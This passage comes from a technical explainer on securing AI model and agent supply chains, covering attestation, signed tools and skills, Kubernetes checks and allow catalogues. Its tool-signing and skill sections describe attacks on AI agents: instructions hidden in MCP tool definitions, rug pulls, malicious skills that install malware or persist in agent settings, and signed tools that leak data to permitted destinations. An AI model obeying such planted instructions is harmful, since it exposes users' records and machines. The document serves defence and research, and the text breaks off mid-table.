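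Revocation works through the verifier, so a machine can keep using a revoked driver if nothing it needs, such as a model key, depends on the attestation result. The nonce in the GPU's report doesn't protect against old software either, because a machine with last year's driver can produce a fresh and accurate report. The verifier will accept that report until NVIDIA revokes the driver version or the operator stops allowing it.

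All this requires at least an occasional connection to NVIDIA. Intel offers a verifier that runs on the customer's site, but it still needs NVIDIA's reference values and certificate statuses. For isolated sites like the financial firm's, NVIDIA's *Customer-Managed Attestation* describes a product called Trust Outpost, which keeps local copies of both. The copies won't include any revocation NVIDIA issued after the last update.

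### The Weight Custody Manifest

Developers of closed models have a particular reason to want attestation, because some customers insist on running the models on their own infrastructure. In September 2026 OPAQUE, a company that sells confidential computing, released a proposed open standard for this case, the Weight Custody Manifest (WCM). OPAQUE's chief platform officer, Imran Siddique, said, "WCM protects the model from the customer" (Pogorelec, 2026, *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*).

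Siddique's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, from the Agentic AI Foundation, describes a manifest that identifies the weights and lists the measurements of the serving software allowed to decrypt them. The developer and the custodian, who runs the key broker, both sign the manifest. The broker must already know which manifest to use. Otherwise, an attacker could write a more permissive one and sign it with other keys.

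As in NVIDIA's key exchange, the protected server creates a temporary key pair and includes the public key in its attestation evidence. The broker encrypts the model key to that public key, so an attacker who passes on somebody else's valid evidence receives a model key that only the original server can decrypt. Permission also expires, so the server must renew it on schedule or stop serving and wipe its copy of the model key.

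In Siddique's public example, a broker released a key when the serving software had the approved measurement. When the measurement changed, the broker refused, with the reason `measurement not in accepted_measurements`. The example used a placeholder key and synthetic evidence instead of attestation by real chips, and it loaded no weights. Pogorelec adds that the broker and the server ran in the same ordinary Python process.

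The standard's 91 public tests all passed, but they also use made-up root certificates and skip the cryptographic checks on GPU evidence. The results are good evidence that the program follows its rules, but they don't help show that the weights stay secret on a customer's server. OPAQUE says it has also run the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel servers in two commercial clouds. Those runs are more relevant, but this is the company's account of its own product. The example also can't show that a server wipes its key, because a Python program can mark a key as deleted while a copy remains in memory.

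### Keeping reference values current

Ordinary maintenance changes the measurements. NVIDIA's *Appendix D. Lifecycle and Change Control* lists updates to firmware, drivers, the host's kernel and the VM's image among the changes that can affect attestation. The operator has to validate each update and approve new reference values before the broker releases keys to the updated machines. If the approval comes late, sound machines can't get their keys. NVIDIA also advises keeping the old values of a VM image in case an update goes wrong, but while the broker accepts those values, an attacker can also return to the old image.

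Repairing a GPU can cause it to fail attestation. Some of NVIDIA's Hopper GPUs can permanently switch off faulty memory channels so that the rest of the device stays usable. This changes the GPU's measurements, and according to an NVIDIA advisory, drivers before version 550.127.05 didn't recognise the change as legitimate, so healthy GPUs failed attestation. Updating the driver fixed the problem, and NVIDIA suggested that customers show the advisory to their security teams in the meantime.

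Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation* lists a similar known issue, in which GPU attestation may fail because one measurement doesn't match. An operator can't tell from the error message whether the cause is a repair, a wrong setting or an attack. Operators who see many harmless failures will be tempted to approve machines manually, which would help an attacker.

### Broken hardware and faulty programs

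The scheme relies on the signing keys staying inside the chips. ANSSI notes that hardware attacks and weak cryptography have exposed such keys, and cites a 2021 attack on AMD's confidential VMs that induced faults in the hardware. With a stolen key, an attacker can sign a false report about any machine, and the verifier can't detect this from the signature because it is valid. Chip makers explicitly exclude physical attacks from the protection their confidential computing products offer, yet a customer who hosts a developer's secret weights may have physical access to the server. ANSSI concludes that the technology is a useful extra layer of defence but isn't secure enough against a hostile administrator who mounts a targeted attack.

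A valid report may also cover less software than the operator assumes. The processor measures the VM's memory at startup, and programs can load later without changing that measurement. The usual solution is a chain in which each program checks the next one before starting it. ANSSI found in October 2025 that customers could not verify this whole chain for confidential VMs on any current cloud service. Some providers didn't release the VM's firmware for review, and the chain usually stopped once the operating system's kernel had started, so it didn't cover the program that serves the model. An organisation with its own hardware can build a complete chain, but needs expert engineers to do it securely.

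A program can have the expected measurement and still be faulty. ANSSI points out that attestation doesn't protect a server with weak passwords. Siddique warns that if the approved serving software has a function that exports the weights, it still has that function after it passes attestation. Likewise, a driver with a use-after-free bug matches its reference values, because NVIDIA generated them from the build that contains the bug.

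## How are tools and agent skills signed, and what does that leave open?

The clinic's model uses a tool from a third company to read scanned letters. The clinic can check the tool's files with digests and a signature, as it does with the model's files. However, the model also reads the tool's definition before using it, and that text can mislead the model even if the tool's code never runs.

### How an agent learns about a tool

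Many AI applications find tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). An MCP server is a program that offers one or more tools, and it can run on the user's machine or on the provider's. Bhatt, Narajala and Habler (2025), in *ETDI*, describe the usual sequence:

1. The application connects to the server and asks for a list of its tools.
2. The server returns the definition of each tool.
3. The application passes the definitions to the model.
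4. When the user asks for something, the model chooses a tool that seems to fit and fills in the inputs. The application may ask the user for approval, typically the first time the tool comes up.
5. The server runs the tool, and the application adds the result to the text the model is working from.

After step 3, the definitions are in the same text as the user's request, and a model can't reliably tell a description from an instruction hidden in it. Suppose the description of the clinic's tool ended with a sentence asking the model to include the patient's full record in every call. The model might comply, and the staff would probably see only the tool's name.

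Security researchers usually call this tool poisoning, but they use the term loosely. Here it means harmful instructions in a tool's definition. Bhatt and colleagues use it for impersonation, in which an attacker copies a known tool's name, description and input format and claims to be the company behind it. Microsoft's *Securing the Model Context Protocol* (2025) applies it to unvetted or low-quality servers that expose dangerous functions.

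Impersonation is easy because a standard MCP definition contains nothing that proves who wrote it. The real tool and the copy look identical in a list, and an application that removes duplicates might keep the attacker's version.

In a "rug pull", a provider changes a tool after the user has approved it. Bhatt and colleagues give the example of a wallpaper tool that at first only downloads pictures. Weeks later, the provider changes the code to also search the user's documents for financial terms and upload what it finds. The name and version number stay the same, so the application doesn't ask for approval again.

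### Pinned and signed definitions

An application can detect changes to a tool's definition by pinning it, or recording its digest when the user approves it. If the server later sends a definition with a different digest, the application blocks the tool or asks the user to approve it again. The application should put the definition in a standard form before computing a digest, because a server may send the same fields in a different order, which would change the digest.

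The pin should cover the server's whole list of tools. The model reads all the definitions together, so a newly added tool could contain instructions about how to use an old one.

Pinning doesn't establish who wrote a definition, so if the user approves an impostor's tool on the first day, the application will go on accepting it. Bhatt and colleagues therefore proposed the Enhanced Tool Definition Interface (ETDI), an extension of MCP in which the provider signs each definition along with a version number and the permissions the tool needs. The application can ship with the provider's public key or get it from a key registry. It then handles each definition as follows.

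| What the application receives | What it does |
|---|---|
| An invalid signature | Rejects the tool |
| A tool it has not seen before | Asks the user |
| The approved version, unchanged | Accepts it |
| The approved version number with different content | Reports tampering and asks the user |
| A newer version | Asks the user |
| An older version | Allows, warns or blocks, depending on policy |

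The application checks the signature first, so changed content under the approved version number must come from somebody with the provider's key. Either the provider broke the versioning rule or an attacker has the key. Asking the user seems too mild, and blocking the tool would be safer. An older version also calls for more than a warning, since it may bring back faults that the provider has fixed.

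ETDI leaves much of the judgement to users. They can understand that a wallpaper tool now requests access to their documents, but few could spot a harmful change in a long description written for a model.

ETDI, which Bhatt and colleagues present as a way to prevent rug pulls, only partly prevents them. Its rules require a new signed version whenever a tool's behaviour changes, but a dishonest provider can ignore that requirement. Bhatt and colleagues also suggest including a digest of the tool's API contract, a formal description of the requests it accepts and the replies it gives. A change to the contract would then require new approval. But the wallpaper tool could start uploading documents without any change to its contract.

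If the tool's code is on the user's machine, an application can detect such a change by computing the code's digest. It can't do this for code on the provider's server, because it sees only the definitions and replies that the server sends. Remote attestation could help if the provider offers it and the measurement covers the tool's code. Otherwise, the user has to trust the provider again with every call.

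### Microsoft's requirements for Windows

In May 2025, Microsoft announced five requirements that MCP servers would have to meet to appear in a registry built into Windows 11, and warned that the requirements could change. A public preview followed in November, according to Microsoft's *Furthering Windows as the premier platform for developers governed by security* (2025).

The documentation available in 2026 covers four of the five for one kind of server, a local program with a Windows package identity. Package identity is a name that Windows ties to an installed application and its publisher. Microsoft's *Register an MCP server from an app with package identity* and *Register an MCP server with an MCP bundle* give the details.

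| Requirement in May 2025 | Documentation in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Code signing | A production release needs a certificate that belongs to Microsoft's trusted root programme |
| Tool definitions that can't change while the server runs | The server's definitions must match those in its manifest exactly, or it can't run in default mode |
| Declared privileges | The developer lists the folders and other resources the server needs, and Windows asks the user for permission |
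| Package identity | Windows hides servers without it unless the user chooses to reduce protections |
| Security testing of interfaces | The registration instructions don't list it as a prerequisite |

The rule on fixed definitions combines pinning with signing. The developer lists every tool, with its description and input format, in a manifest inside the application package, so the package's signature covers the text the model will receive. If the developer changes a description only on the server, it no longer matches the manifest.

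Windows can make this comparison because applications don't connect to registered servers directly. Origin's *ODR* (2026), a security company's reverse engineering of the registry software, found that the software passes messages between the application and the server, and starts the server under a separate user account, away from the user's files.

This separation has a large gap. Microsoft says that a separated server can still use the internet, and that permission to read the user's files applies to the whole application, so granting it for one server grants it to every other server the application uses. If the clinic let its document reader open a folder of letters, a weather tool in the same application could read the letters and send them elsewhere, regardless of the privileges it had declared.

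As documented, the strict rules also don't cover remote servers, whose code the user is least able to inspect. According to Microsoft, a user can register one with a command that contains only its web address, and the instructions don't require a signature or a fixed list of tools. In a registry listing that Origin published, a remote test server had a name and an address but no tool definitions, and its version field was blank. That is a single test entry, so Windows may check remote tools in a way the listing doesn't show.

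Few people may be using any of this yet. In March 2026, Origin found the registry only in test releases of Windows, behind a setting for experimental features. In May, Microsoft still called it a prerelease product. Microsoft also intends to apply the signing rule to agents themselves. Its *Preparing for what's next* (2025) lists revocable signatures from trusted sources among its principles for agents.

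### Signed skills

An agent skill's instructions are in a file called `SKILL.md`. The agent loads them when a task matches the skill's description, so a skill can mislead the model, just as a tool definition can. A skill can also supply code for the agent to run.

In May 2026, NVIDIA announced that it was signing its own published skills with OMS, the format it uses for models. NVIDIA's *Verify Signed Agent Skills* explains that each signature covers a skill's whole folder, including the instructions and scripts. NVIDIA says it is "publicly experimenting" with this.

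For production use, the guide recommends a strict check that fails if the folder contains an extra file. But both example commands in NVIDIA's announcement use the option to ignore unsigned files. This is risky because an agent may read any file it finds in the folder.

Users download NVIDIA's certificate from the same GitHub repository as the skills, so a new user could receive a false certificate. NVIDIA's models carry the same risk.

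NVIDIA's *A Trust Pipeline for Agent Skills* describes how skills are reviewed before they are signed. A scanner called SkillSpector looks for security risks, and agents attempt a set of tasks with and without the skill to see whether it helps. The developer also completes a skill card stating the skill's owner, purpose and known risks. The skill is signed last so that users can confirm they have the reviewed version.

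Even so, the scanner skips some parts of the folder, including the files for the evaluation tasks, while the signature covers the whole folder. A valid signature therefore doesn't mean that the scanner examined every file. NVIDIA also says more generally, "Signing does not prove a skill is safe."

How much safety the scan adds depends on the scanner. *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 configurations of skill scanners, though not SkillSpector, on 3,944 malicious skills and 4,000 presumed harmless. The best found 98.4% of the malicious skills but also flagged 937 of the harmless ones. Someone would have to review those false alarms before signing.

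Other scanners struggled when the attack was in the instructions, with no suspicious code to find. Two that use language models caught only about a third of the skills that told an agent to put biased or false content in its answers. These figures don't predict how scanners would do against real attackers, because a language model wrote most of the malicious skills for the benchmark. VirusTotal, a service that runs many antivirus programs, found 21.6% of all the malicious skills but 87.9% of those the researchers collected from the wild.

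### Instructions that lead outside the folder

The 703 malicious skills found in the wild came from ClawHub, a public site for sharing skills. Guo and colleagues found that 607 of them used a fake prerequisite. Each of these skills appeared to do something useful, such as working with office documents, but came with instructions for the user or the agent to first install another program, which was the malware.

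Guo and colleagues did not test signed skills, but a signature would cover the instruction to install the program, and verification would succeed because nobody had changed that instruction. The malware is not in the folder, so the manifest has no digest for it. A skill from an honest publisher has a similar weakness if it links to a download that somebody later replaces. The publisher can put the download's digest in the signed folder, but this helps only if the agent or an installer checks it before running the download.

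Signatures would still have offered some protection against these skills, because an agent that accepts only skills signed by known companies would have refused uploads from strangers. That protection depends on the choice of publishers, and it fails if a trusted publisher signs a bad instruction.

The 86% figure is not a reliable estimate of how many malicious skills use this trick, because two accounts had uploaded 569 of the 703. Guo and colleagues started from public reports of malicious skills and then looked for others by the same accounts, so their method favoured large campaigns that someone had already reported.

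A few of the skills attacked the agent itself. One had a setup script that added a command to the agent's settings. Each new session then downloaded and ran the attacker's code, even if the user never used the skill again. Because the command was in the settings file, checking the skill's folder afterwards would reveal nothing, and deleting the skill would not remove the command.

### A signed tool that leaks data

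Even if the signed package contains all of a tool's code and the tool runs on the user's own machine, its publisher may have hidden malicious code in it, or an attacker may have added some to a library it uses. Operators can reduce the danger by limiting which internet addresses the tool may contact. Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues (2026), in *Signed, Sealed, Leaked*, tested how much this helps.

The main example is a tool that reads text from scanned documents using an outside service, which is allowed to see invoices but not salary records. The tool does its advertised job, but a hidden routine keeps a copy of any salary sheet the tool handles. When the agent later asks it to read an invoice, the tool adds the salary data to the request. The tool's signature is valid, and the request goes to a permitted destination.

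Aun and colleagues ran this tool under MCPGuard-Dynamic, an open-source program from Meta that restricts the files and destinations a tool can use. Each session made six tool calls on personnel, board, financial and public documents. The tool leaked data in all three trials under each of the program's seven configurations. A variant that took its extra data only from files it was allowed to read also leaked every time.

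With its network controls on, MCPGuard-Dynamic blocked every attempt to send data directly to an address that was not on the permitted list. It is not designed to check which documents go to a permitted address.

A larger test gave the same result. Aun and colleagues used a language model to write variants of a note-reading tool, each containing hidden code. They signed 92 packages and kept the 91 that worked normally and leaked data when nothing stopped them. A destination allowlist stopped all 71 that sent data to an attacker's server and none of the 20 that sent it to a permitted one. The overall 78% success rate isn't very informative, because it depends on how many of each kind the researchers made. An attacker who knows about the list would choose a permitted destination.

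Inspecting the code before signing would not have been a reliable fix. Aun and colleagues hand-wrote another 52 signed releases with hidden code. After they disguised the code, a scan of the files flagged only one. A test that called each tool three times with decoy data flagged 28, but it missed some of the tools that leak data only at a particular moment or when they receive a particular document.

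### Limiting what the tool can see

Aun and colleagues propose a defence called germline execution, which assumes that the tool's code may be hostile and controls which data it receives. The operator gives each document x a set of labels ℓ(x), and gives each recipient d a clearance c(d), the set of labels it may see. The documents that d may see in a call are

V(d) = {x : ℓ(x) ⊆ c(d)},

the ones whose labels are all within its clearance.

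Take a call that involves an invoice labelled *finance* and a salary sheet labelled *hr*. The text-reading service has clearance for *finance*, and the agent for both. The call then works like this:

1. When the tool was installed, the system verified its signature and started it in a clean process, the "germline", which never receives user data.
2. A trusted program called the broker works out V(d) for the service and for the agent. They differ, so it makes two copies of the clean process.
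3. One copy receives the invoice and only the name of the salary sheet. The broker sends this copy's request to the service.
4. The other copy receives both documents and produces the answer for the agent. The broker never delivers this copy's requests to the service.
5. The broker destroys both copies, so the tool can't carry anything over to the next call in its own memory.

The hidden routine still runs, but the copy that can reach the service has no salary data to add. If the other copy tries to send some, its request differs from the one the broker delivered. The broker records the difference, and somebody else can later rerun the signed tool to check whether it misbehaved.

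Aun and colleagues compared this design with weaker ones in 153 attack runs (51 attacks, three trials each). Every protected document contained a random marker, and they counted a leak when the marker reached a recipient without clearance.

| Protection | Runs with a detected leak |
|---|---|
| Signature and pinned publisher key | 114 |
| The same, plus labels on the tool's output | 108 |
| The same, plus limits on files and destinations | 51 |
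| The same, plus a new process for every call | 15 |
| A clean copy for every call, holding all of the call's data | 9 |
| Germline execution | 0 |

In six of the 114 runs, the same leak also occurred with an honest version of the tool, so the hidden code was responsible for 108. Giving the tool no memory of earlier calls caused the drop from 51 to 15. Stopping the remaining leaks required separating the data within a call.

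The zero result is encouraging, but the researchers wrote both the attacks and the defence, and the test could miss a marker in an encoding it didn't recognise. Aun and colleagues also prove that a recipient's requests can't depend on documents outside its clearance. The proof assumes the operating system's kernel, the broker and the operator's labels are correct, and it doesn't cover information sent through the timing of requests.

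The defence adds modest overhead. The researchers made 780 calls to four ordinary MCP servers without changing the servers' code. Every reply was the same as without the defence, apart from the time shown by a clock tool. The median time per call rose from between 1 and 18 milliseconds to between 39 and 110 milliseconds, which matters little when a language model takes seconds to finish a task. Setting up the labels is probably a bigger burden, since somebody has to decide which documents each service may see. Tools that keep information in their own memory also have to be changed to store it through the broker.

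Germline execution doesn't help if the permitted recipient is dishonest. The company that reads the clinic's scanned letters has to receive them, and nothing on the clinic's machine can stop it from keeping them. The defence also doesn't check whether a request is wanted, so a tool could still send a harmful command, such as one to delete records, to a service it is allowed to use.

A remote tool is harder to contain because the broker can't copy a process on someone else's server. Aun and colleagues treat each reply from such a tool as if it contained everything the tool had ever been allowed to read. This stopped a leak in their test, but it also blocked three public posts by an honest tool, while ordinary labels blocked one.

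## Where should the check take place?

The clinic has one enforcement point, the server, which checks the files each time it starts. A larger organisation could check a model at several points between the developer's upload and the first question from a user. Files can change along the way, so for a check to be useful, the component doing it must either read the bytes that will run or approve a digest that a later component will enforce.

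| Enforcement point | What the component sees | What can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Upload to a hub | The publisher's files | Copies on mirrors and on users' disks |
| Entry to an internal registry | The files the organisation will distribute | The copy a server fetches, unless it asks for a digest |
| Scheduling on a cluster | A reference to the files | Everything, unless the reference fixes a digest and the download enforces it |
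| Download | The bytes as they arrive | The files on disk before loading |
| Loading into memory | The bytes the model will use | The weights in memory |
| Tool call | The tool's definition and inputs, and its code if it is local | The data the tool acts on, and a remote tool's code |

### Hubs and internal registries

A hub can reject an unsigned model before anyone downloads it, but it can't check the copy on a user's disk or determine what each user is willing to run. CoSAI wants a model's users to decide which policies to enforce, so they can react more easily when an attacker compromises a supplier. OpenSSF quotes Maruseac's advice to sign a model at training and "verify it every time you use it".

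IBM asks people who verify a downloaded Granite model by hand to fetch the large files with three commands, make sure that no file in the folder has changed, install the verification software and run it with the expected signer's address.

An internal registry, an organisation's own store of files for its machines, is a good place for slow work such as testing, because the organisation does the work once per version instead of once per server. The Kubernetes project does something similar with the public registry for its container images. According to Kubernetes' *One Signed Answer* (2026), the signature on an image confirms only that the image went through the project's official release process. To check how an image was built, a user would have to know each project's builder, source repository and the identity that signs the provenance, and few people do this in practice. The registry's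 maintainers now offer signed summaries of their own checks, so a user can verify one statement instead.

Such a summary still applies to only one image, so it doesn't protect a server that requests "the latest version" from the registry and receives a different one.

### What a cluster can check before a server starts

Kubernetes runs programs in pods, which are groups of containers that share a machine. Before scheduling a pod on a machine, the cluster accepts or rejects the request to create it, a step called admission. Every new pod goes through admission, so it is a convenient place to enforce a rule. However, the admission check reads only the pod's specification, a short text, and not the model's weights.

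A July 2026 study of KServe, an open-source system for serving models on Kubernetes, examined when this matters. KServe has four main ways to deliver a model. In two, the machine's container software fetches the weights as part of an image. In the other two, a program called the storage initializer fetches them from inside the pod before the model server starts.

| Delivery path | How the weights arrive | Who fetches them | Can admission bind the bytes? |
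|---|---|---|---|
| Modelcar | In an image that runs as a container beside the server | Container software | Yes |
| `oci+native://` | In an image that Kubernetes mounts as a folder | Container software | Yes |
| `oci+fetch://` | In an image that a program in the pod downloads | Storage initializer | No |
| `s3://`, `gs://`, `hf://` | As files from cloud storage or Hugging Face | Storage initializer | No |

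If a reference to an image includes its digest, the admission check can verify a signature on that digest without reading 140 GB of weights, and the container software will later reject an image whose bytes don't match it. A reference with only a version name such as "latest" doesn't offer this protection, since whoever controls the registry can attach the name to another image.

When the storage initializer fetches the model, the specification checked at admission contains an address, and the download happens afterwards. Somebody who controls the storage can replace the files in between. Admission could look up the current files, find their digest and write it into the specification, but this would help only if the initializer compared the download with that digest. Components at admission can't make this comparison because they don't handle the download.

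The study therefore recommends that operators enforce the check at admission if the reference there can be tied to the bytes, and otherwise in the component the bytes pass through. It advises against repeating the image check inside KServe because this would create two half-trusted enforcement points.

In July, the study noted that existing tools for verifying image signatures would still need configuring to look at images mounted as folders. Mikhalev (2026), in *AI-BOM at Admission*, has since published a working configuration for Kyverno, a program that applies rules at admission. His policy accepts a model image only if it meets these conditions:

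- It comes from the cluster's internal registry, and the reference includes a digest.
- The operator's key signed the image.
- The same key signed an AI bill of materials, a machine-readable description of the model.
- That description declares a licence the site allows, which here means Apache 2.0 or MIT.

Mikhalev tests the policy daily with seven pods, one that it should admit and six that each break a rule. In a run on 18 October, the cluster admitted the valid pod and refused the others for the intended reasons. It refused a model signed with the trusted key because the description declared a GPL licence. The cluster read that licence from what the operator had signed and did not check it independently. Mikhalev designed both the policy and the tests, so the result shows that the mechanism works but not how well it would resist an attacker.

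Packaging a model as an image slows its first start on a machine but speeds up later ones. In the KServe study, a server with a 140 GB model took about 76 minutes to give its first prediction when the machine had to fetch the image, and 39 minutes when it downloaded plain files. Fetching the image is slower because the container software writes the data to disk and then unpacks it. The software also keeps a copy, so later starts on the same machine took 11.7 seconds, whereas the plain-file path repeated the download and took 40.7 minutes. An operator who often restarts or adds servers therefore gets faster starts as well as a simpler check. But most models are not packaged as images, so a rule at admission can't protect them.

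### Checking during the download

For those models, the study proposes a check in the storage initializer, before it hands the files to the model server. The operator specifies an expected digest, an OMS signer, or both. A signer alone isn't enough, because an attacker could substitute another model signed by the same developer. The policy therefore also names the model and, where possible, its version. How to make sure the version is current remains an open question.

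The time the check adds depends mainly on when the initializer computes the digests. The study timed a plain download, a download with SHA-256 hashing as the data arrived, and a download followed by a separate hashing pass.

| Model size | Download only | Hashing during download | Hashing afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 GB | 190.3 s | 190.4 s | 203.6 s |
| 140 GB | 2,220.4 s | 2,219.8 s | 3,406.8 s |

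For the 140 GB model, hashing during the download added less than 0.1% to the download time, while hashing afterwards added 53.4%, or almost 20 minutes. During the download, the processor can hash the data that has already arrived while it waits for more, but a separate pass has to read the files from disk again. Hashing the clinic's 14 GB model afterwards would add only 7.0%, because the test machine had 32 GB of memory and could keep most of the files there after the download.

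These percentages come from one machine with a fairly slow disk. The larger download averaged about 63 MB a second, which left the processor plenty of spare time. On a much faster connection, hashing could become the bottleneck, and on a faster disk a second pass would take less time. Hashing during the download seems sound in either case, but the "under 0.1%" figure may not hold on other setups.

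The study also left out the signature step. Checking a signature takes about the same time whatever the model's size, but keyless signing can add network requests, which nobody has measured in this setting. The same person wrote the study, the two newer image paths and the proposed check, although the raw data are public.

The check was still a proposal under review in July 2026. KServe's documentation lists the storage initializer's functions, which include downloading models and logging in to protected storage but not verifying digests or signatures. Operators shouldn't assume that KServe checks the models it downloads.

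For models already on a disk attached to the cluster, Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* describes an alternative, an add-on that puts an extra container into a pod. This container runs first and verifies the model's OMS signature. If verification fails, the pod doesn't start. Sigstore describes the software as alpha, an early stage of development.

When the cluster creates a pod, the add-on checks it only if it carries a particular label. Anyone who writes a pod's specification can avoid the check by leaving out the label, so an organisation would need a separate admission rule that refuses model servers without it. Each namespace (a section of a cluster, often belonging to one team) can also have only one verification policy, which is awkward for a team that uses models from two developers.

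### When the check fails or can't finish

The proposed KServe check has an enforce mode and a warn mode. In enforce mode, it refuses to start the model if any error occurs, including a missing signature file, an unreachable source of trusted keys or a crash in the verifier. A check that refused only on a mismatch would be easy to bypass, because an attacker who can replace the weights in a storage folder can usually also delete the signature next to them.

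In warn mode, the server starts anyway and the cluster records the problem. The warning may help someone investigate later, but the altered model is already answering questions, and a pickle file may already have run a malicious command. Warn mode is useful for a short time when an organisation introduces checks, because it reveals which existing models have no valid signature. The study recommends a deadline for ending it. The proposal also lets only the cluster's administrators choose warn mode, so that individual teams can't switch their own servers back to it.

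Failing closed lets an attacker stop new servers from starting by deleting a signature file or altering one byte of the weights. The study explicitly accepts this as the better of two bad outcomes. The added risk is often small, since somebody who can delete the signature could probably delete the model and cause the same outage. The risk is larger when verification depends on a service outside the organisation, because an attacker who blocks that service could stop servers whose models are sound.

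Ordinary faults can also stop a server from starting. In the study's tests with the 140 GB model, the storage initializer ran out of its allotted memory, and the system kept killing it until the limit was four times as high. An organisation that enforces checks should therefore keep a verified copy of each model close to the servers, and decide in advance how staff will work if a server fails to start. The clinic's doctors can read the referral letters themselves for a morning, but a busy emergency department might need a second server.

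Software can also fail open by accident. The study's author fixed two faults in KServe's automated tests that could let them run before the cluster had fully started. A test of an enforcement rule proves little if the enforcing component isn't running yet, which is a good reason to include items that the system must refuse, as Mikhalev does.

### Files that change after the check

Security engineers call the interval between verifying something and using it the time-of-check to time-of-use gap. The storage initializer leaves such a gap because it writes the model to a temporary folder that the server reads later. Another container in the pod with permission to write to that folder could change the model after it has passed the check.

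Operators can narrow the gap between the check and the load by giving every other container read-only access. Kubernetes (2026) also added permission settings in version 1.37 that can stop one container from deleting another's files in a temporary folder and stop programs from running from a folder that containers can write to. These settings don't verify anything, but they give an attacker fewer ways to interfere during that gap.

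Restarts are easier to overlook. If a model server crashes, Kubernetes normally restarts its container in the same pod without rerunning the initializer, so the server reads the files again without a new check. An organisation may also want to save a check's result to avoid repeating the check. According to the KServe study, the result should be tied to a digest and never to an address, since the files at an address can change. But recomputing the digest means reading the whole model, so reusing the result saves work only if something else guarantees that the files haven't changed.

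The fast restarts with images depend on the assumption that the stored copy hasn't changed since it was checked. Servers started in about 11.5 seconds whether the model was 2 GB or 140 GB. Reading 140 GB from the test machine's disk would take almost 18 minutes, so the container software can't have hashed the stored copy again. An attacker with full control of the machine could alter that copy, and the next server would load the altered copy even though admission had approved the correct digest.

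Checking as the model loads avoids most of these problems. Gan and Ghodsi argue that a model should ideally be verified before every use, because insiders can alter files that passed an earlier check. Their system, Sentry, hashes weights on the GPU and is meant to catch any tampering that occurs before the weights reach GPU memory, including on the user's own disk. If the weights are secret, a key broker can enforce the decision at this stage, as in the Agentic AI Foundation's design.

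*BadEngram* (2026) tested a check run just before loading against an attack on models that look up information in a memory table stored alongside the ordinary weights. The attack changed six arrays of weights that connect the table to the rest of a Qwen model but left the table unchanged, so a check of only the table would have missed it. The verifier accepted the original model and rejected the altered one, identifying exactly those six arrays.

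### Weights that change in memory

Even a perfect check at loading can't prevent later changes to the copy in memory. Computer memory stores bits as electric charge, and accessing some rows very rapidly can flip bits in neighbouring rows, an effect called Rowhammer. *GPUHammer* (2025) demonstrated this on NVIDIA GPUs and used it to reduce the accuracy of models by up to 80%. The attack left the files on disk unchanged, so their digests would still have matched.

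NVIDIA recommends turning on error correction, which repairs single flipped bits. Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) found in *GPUThor* that this is no longer sufficient. They produced many more flips than earlier attacks, sometimes several so close together that error correction couldn't repair them. On a GPU with error correction turned on, they caused a crash about once an hour on average. They also showed that an ordinary user could gain full control of the machine.

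The attacker must be able to run programs on the same GPU, which is most plausible when several cloud customers share one. Lin and colleagues tested four workstation GPUs with GDDR6 memory, so their results may not apply to data-centre GPUs with other types of memory. For the clinic, which has its own server and runs only approved software, this attack is probably a smaller worry than a careless update.

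Hashing the weights again while the model runs could reveal such changes. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) proposes doing this on the GPU, with a trusted execution environment to protect the verifier. Part of the design is intended for Intel hardware features that were not yet available. Repeated checks would detect a change only after it had happened, by which time the model might have given wrong answers.

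### Checking each tool call

An agent chooses its tools and fills in their inputs after the checks on its files have finished. The application can repeat its checks on a tool's definition and local code at each call, but these checks don't cover the data the tool will act on.

That data can change between two calls. Suppose the clinic's agent uses one tool to identify the patient a scanned letter is about, and another to file the letter in that patient's record. If somebody replaces the scan after the first call, the agent files the wrong letter, even though both tools are genuine and work correctly.

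*Mind the Gap* (2025) proposes a monitor for this problem. GPT-4o reads the tools' descriptions and labels each ordered pair that could leave such a gap. While the agent works, the monitor watches for those pairs and replaces each with a single combined tool, which removes the pause in which the agent decides what to do next. The monitor can miss a risky pair if GPT-4o labels it wrongly or if a description leaves out what the tool does. The combined tool must also keep the data fixed while it runs, because another program could still change the scan between its two steps.

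## What do allow catalogues achieve, and where do they fail?

An allow catalogue can stop a malicious artifact that nobody has recognised, because the machine refuses everything that isn't on the list. For example, the README file of the agent skill `omnicogg` began with a command that installed password-stealing malware, followed by 22 MB of padding. Many scanners skip very large files. According to Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research team, VirusTotal still rated the skill clean in mid-May 2026 and users could still download it, two months after a security company had exposed it. A machine with an allow catalogue would have refused the skill without inspecting it, unless somebody had approved it.

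This protection depends on how the entry identifies the artifact, and on how carefully somebody checked the artifact before listing it.

### Entries by name, signer and digest

The clinic's IT manager could list the document-reading tool by its name, by its publisher's key or by its digest.

| Entry matches | What the clinic could admit by mistake | When the entry needs updating |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Any file that uses the name, including an impostor's | When the product changes its name |
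| Signer | Anything signed with that key, including untested and outdated releases | When the publisher changes its key |
| Digest | Only the approved bytes, which may have an unnoticed fault or fetch other code | At every release |

Names are weak identifiers because anyone can choose one. Koi's *ClawHavoc* (2026) lists 29 malicious skills named after ClawHub, the public skill marketplace. Most added a random suffix, as in `clawhub-6yr3b`, and a few misspelled the name, as in `cllawhub`. An exact match would reject these unless whoever wrote the catalogue entry had copied the wrong name. One skill was named `clawhub`, so an entry for that name would have admitted it.

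Listing a signer in the allow catalogue blocks software from unlisted publishers and needs little upkeep. However, the clinic would also accept the publisher's next release before testing it, and last year's release with its known faults. A trusted publisher can also lose control of its account or key. Bitdefender's *Technical Advisory* describes a ClawHub publisher with an account from 2016 who uploaded both clean and malicious skills, a pattern Bitdefender considers typical of a stolen account.

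A digest is the strictest of the three, but it doesn't cover what the artifact downloads later. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a demonstration in which a skill's script used a software package without specifying a version. An attacker could publish a malicious version of that package after the review, and the script would install it the next time it ran. The reviewer must therefore check that the script specifies exact versions.

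Digest entries also take the most work. Suppose the clinic's model has two releases a year, the serving container 12 and the tool 26. The IT manager would have to approve 40 releases a year with digest entries, but would need only three signer entries, which rarely change. A sensible compromise might be to use a digest for the model, which changes rarely, and to accept the container from its known signer within a tested range of versions, so that security fixes arrive quickly.

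### What a sound entry contains

The entry should also record what the approval was for and how long it lasts. For the document reader, it might look like this:

| Field | Example | Why it is there |
|---|---|---|
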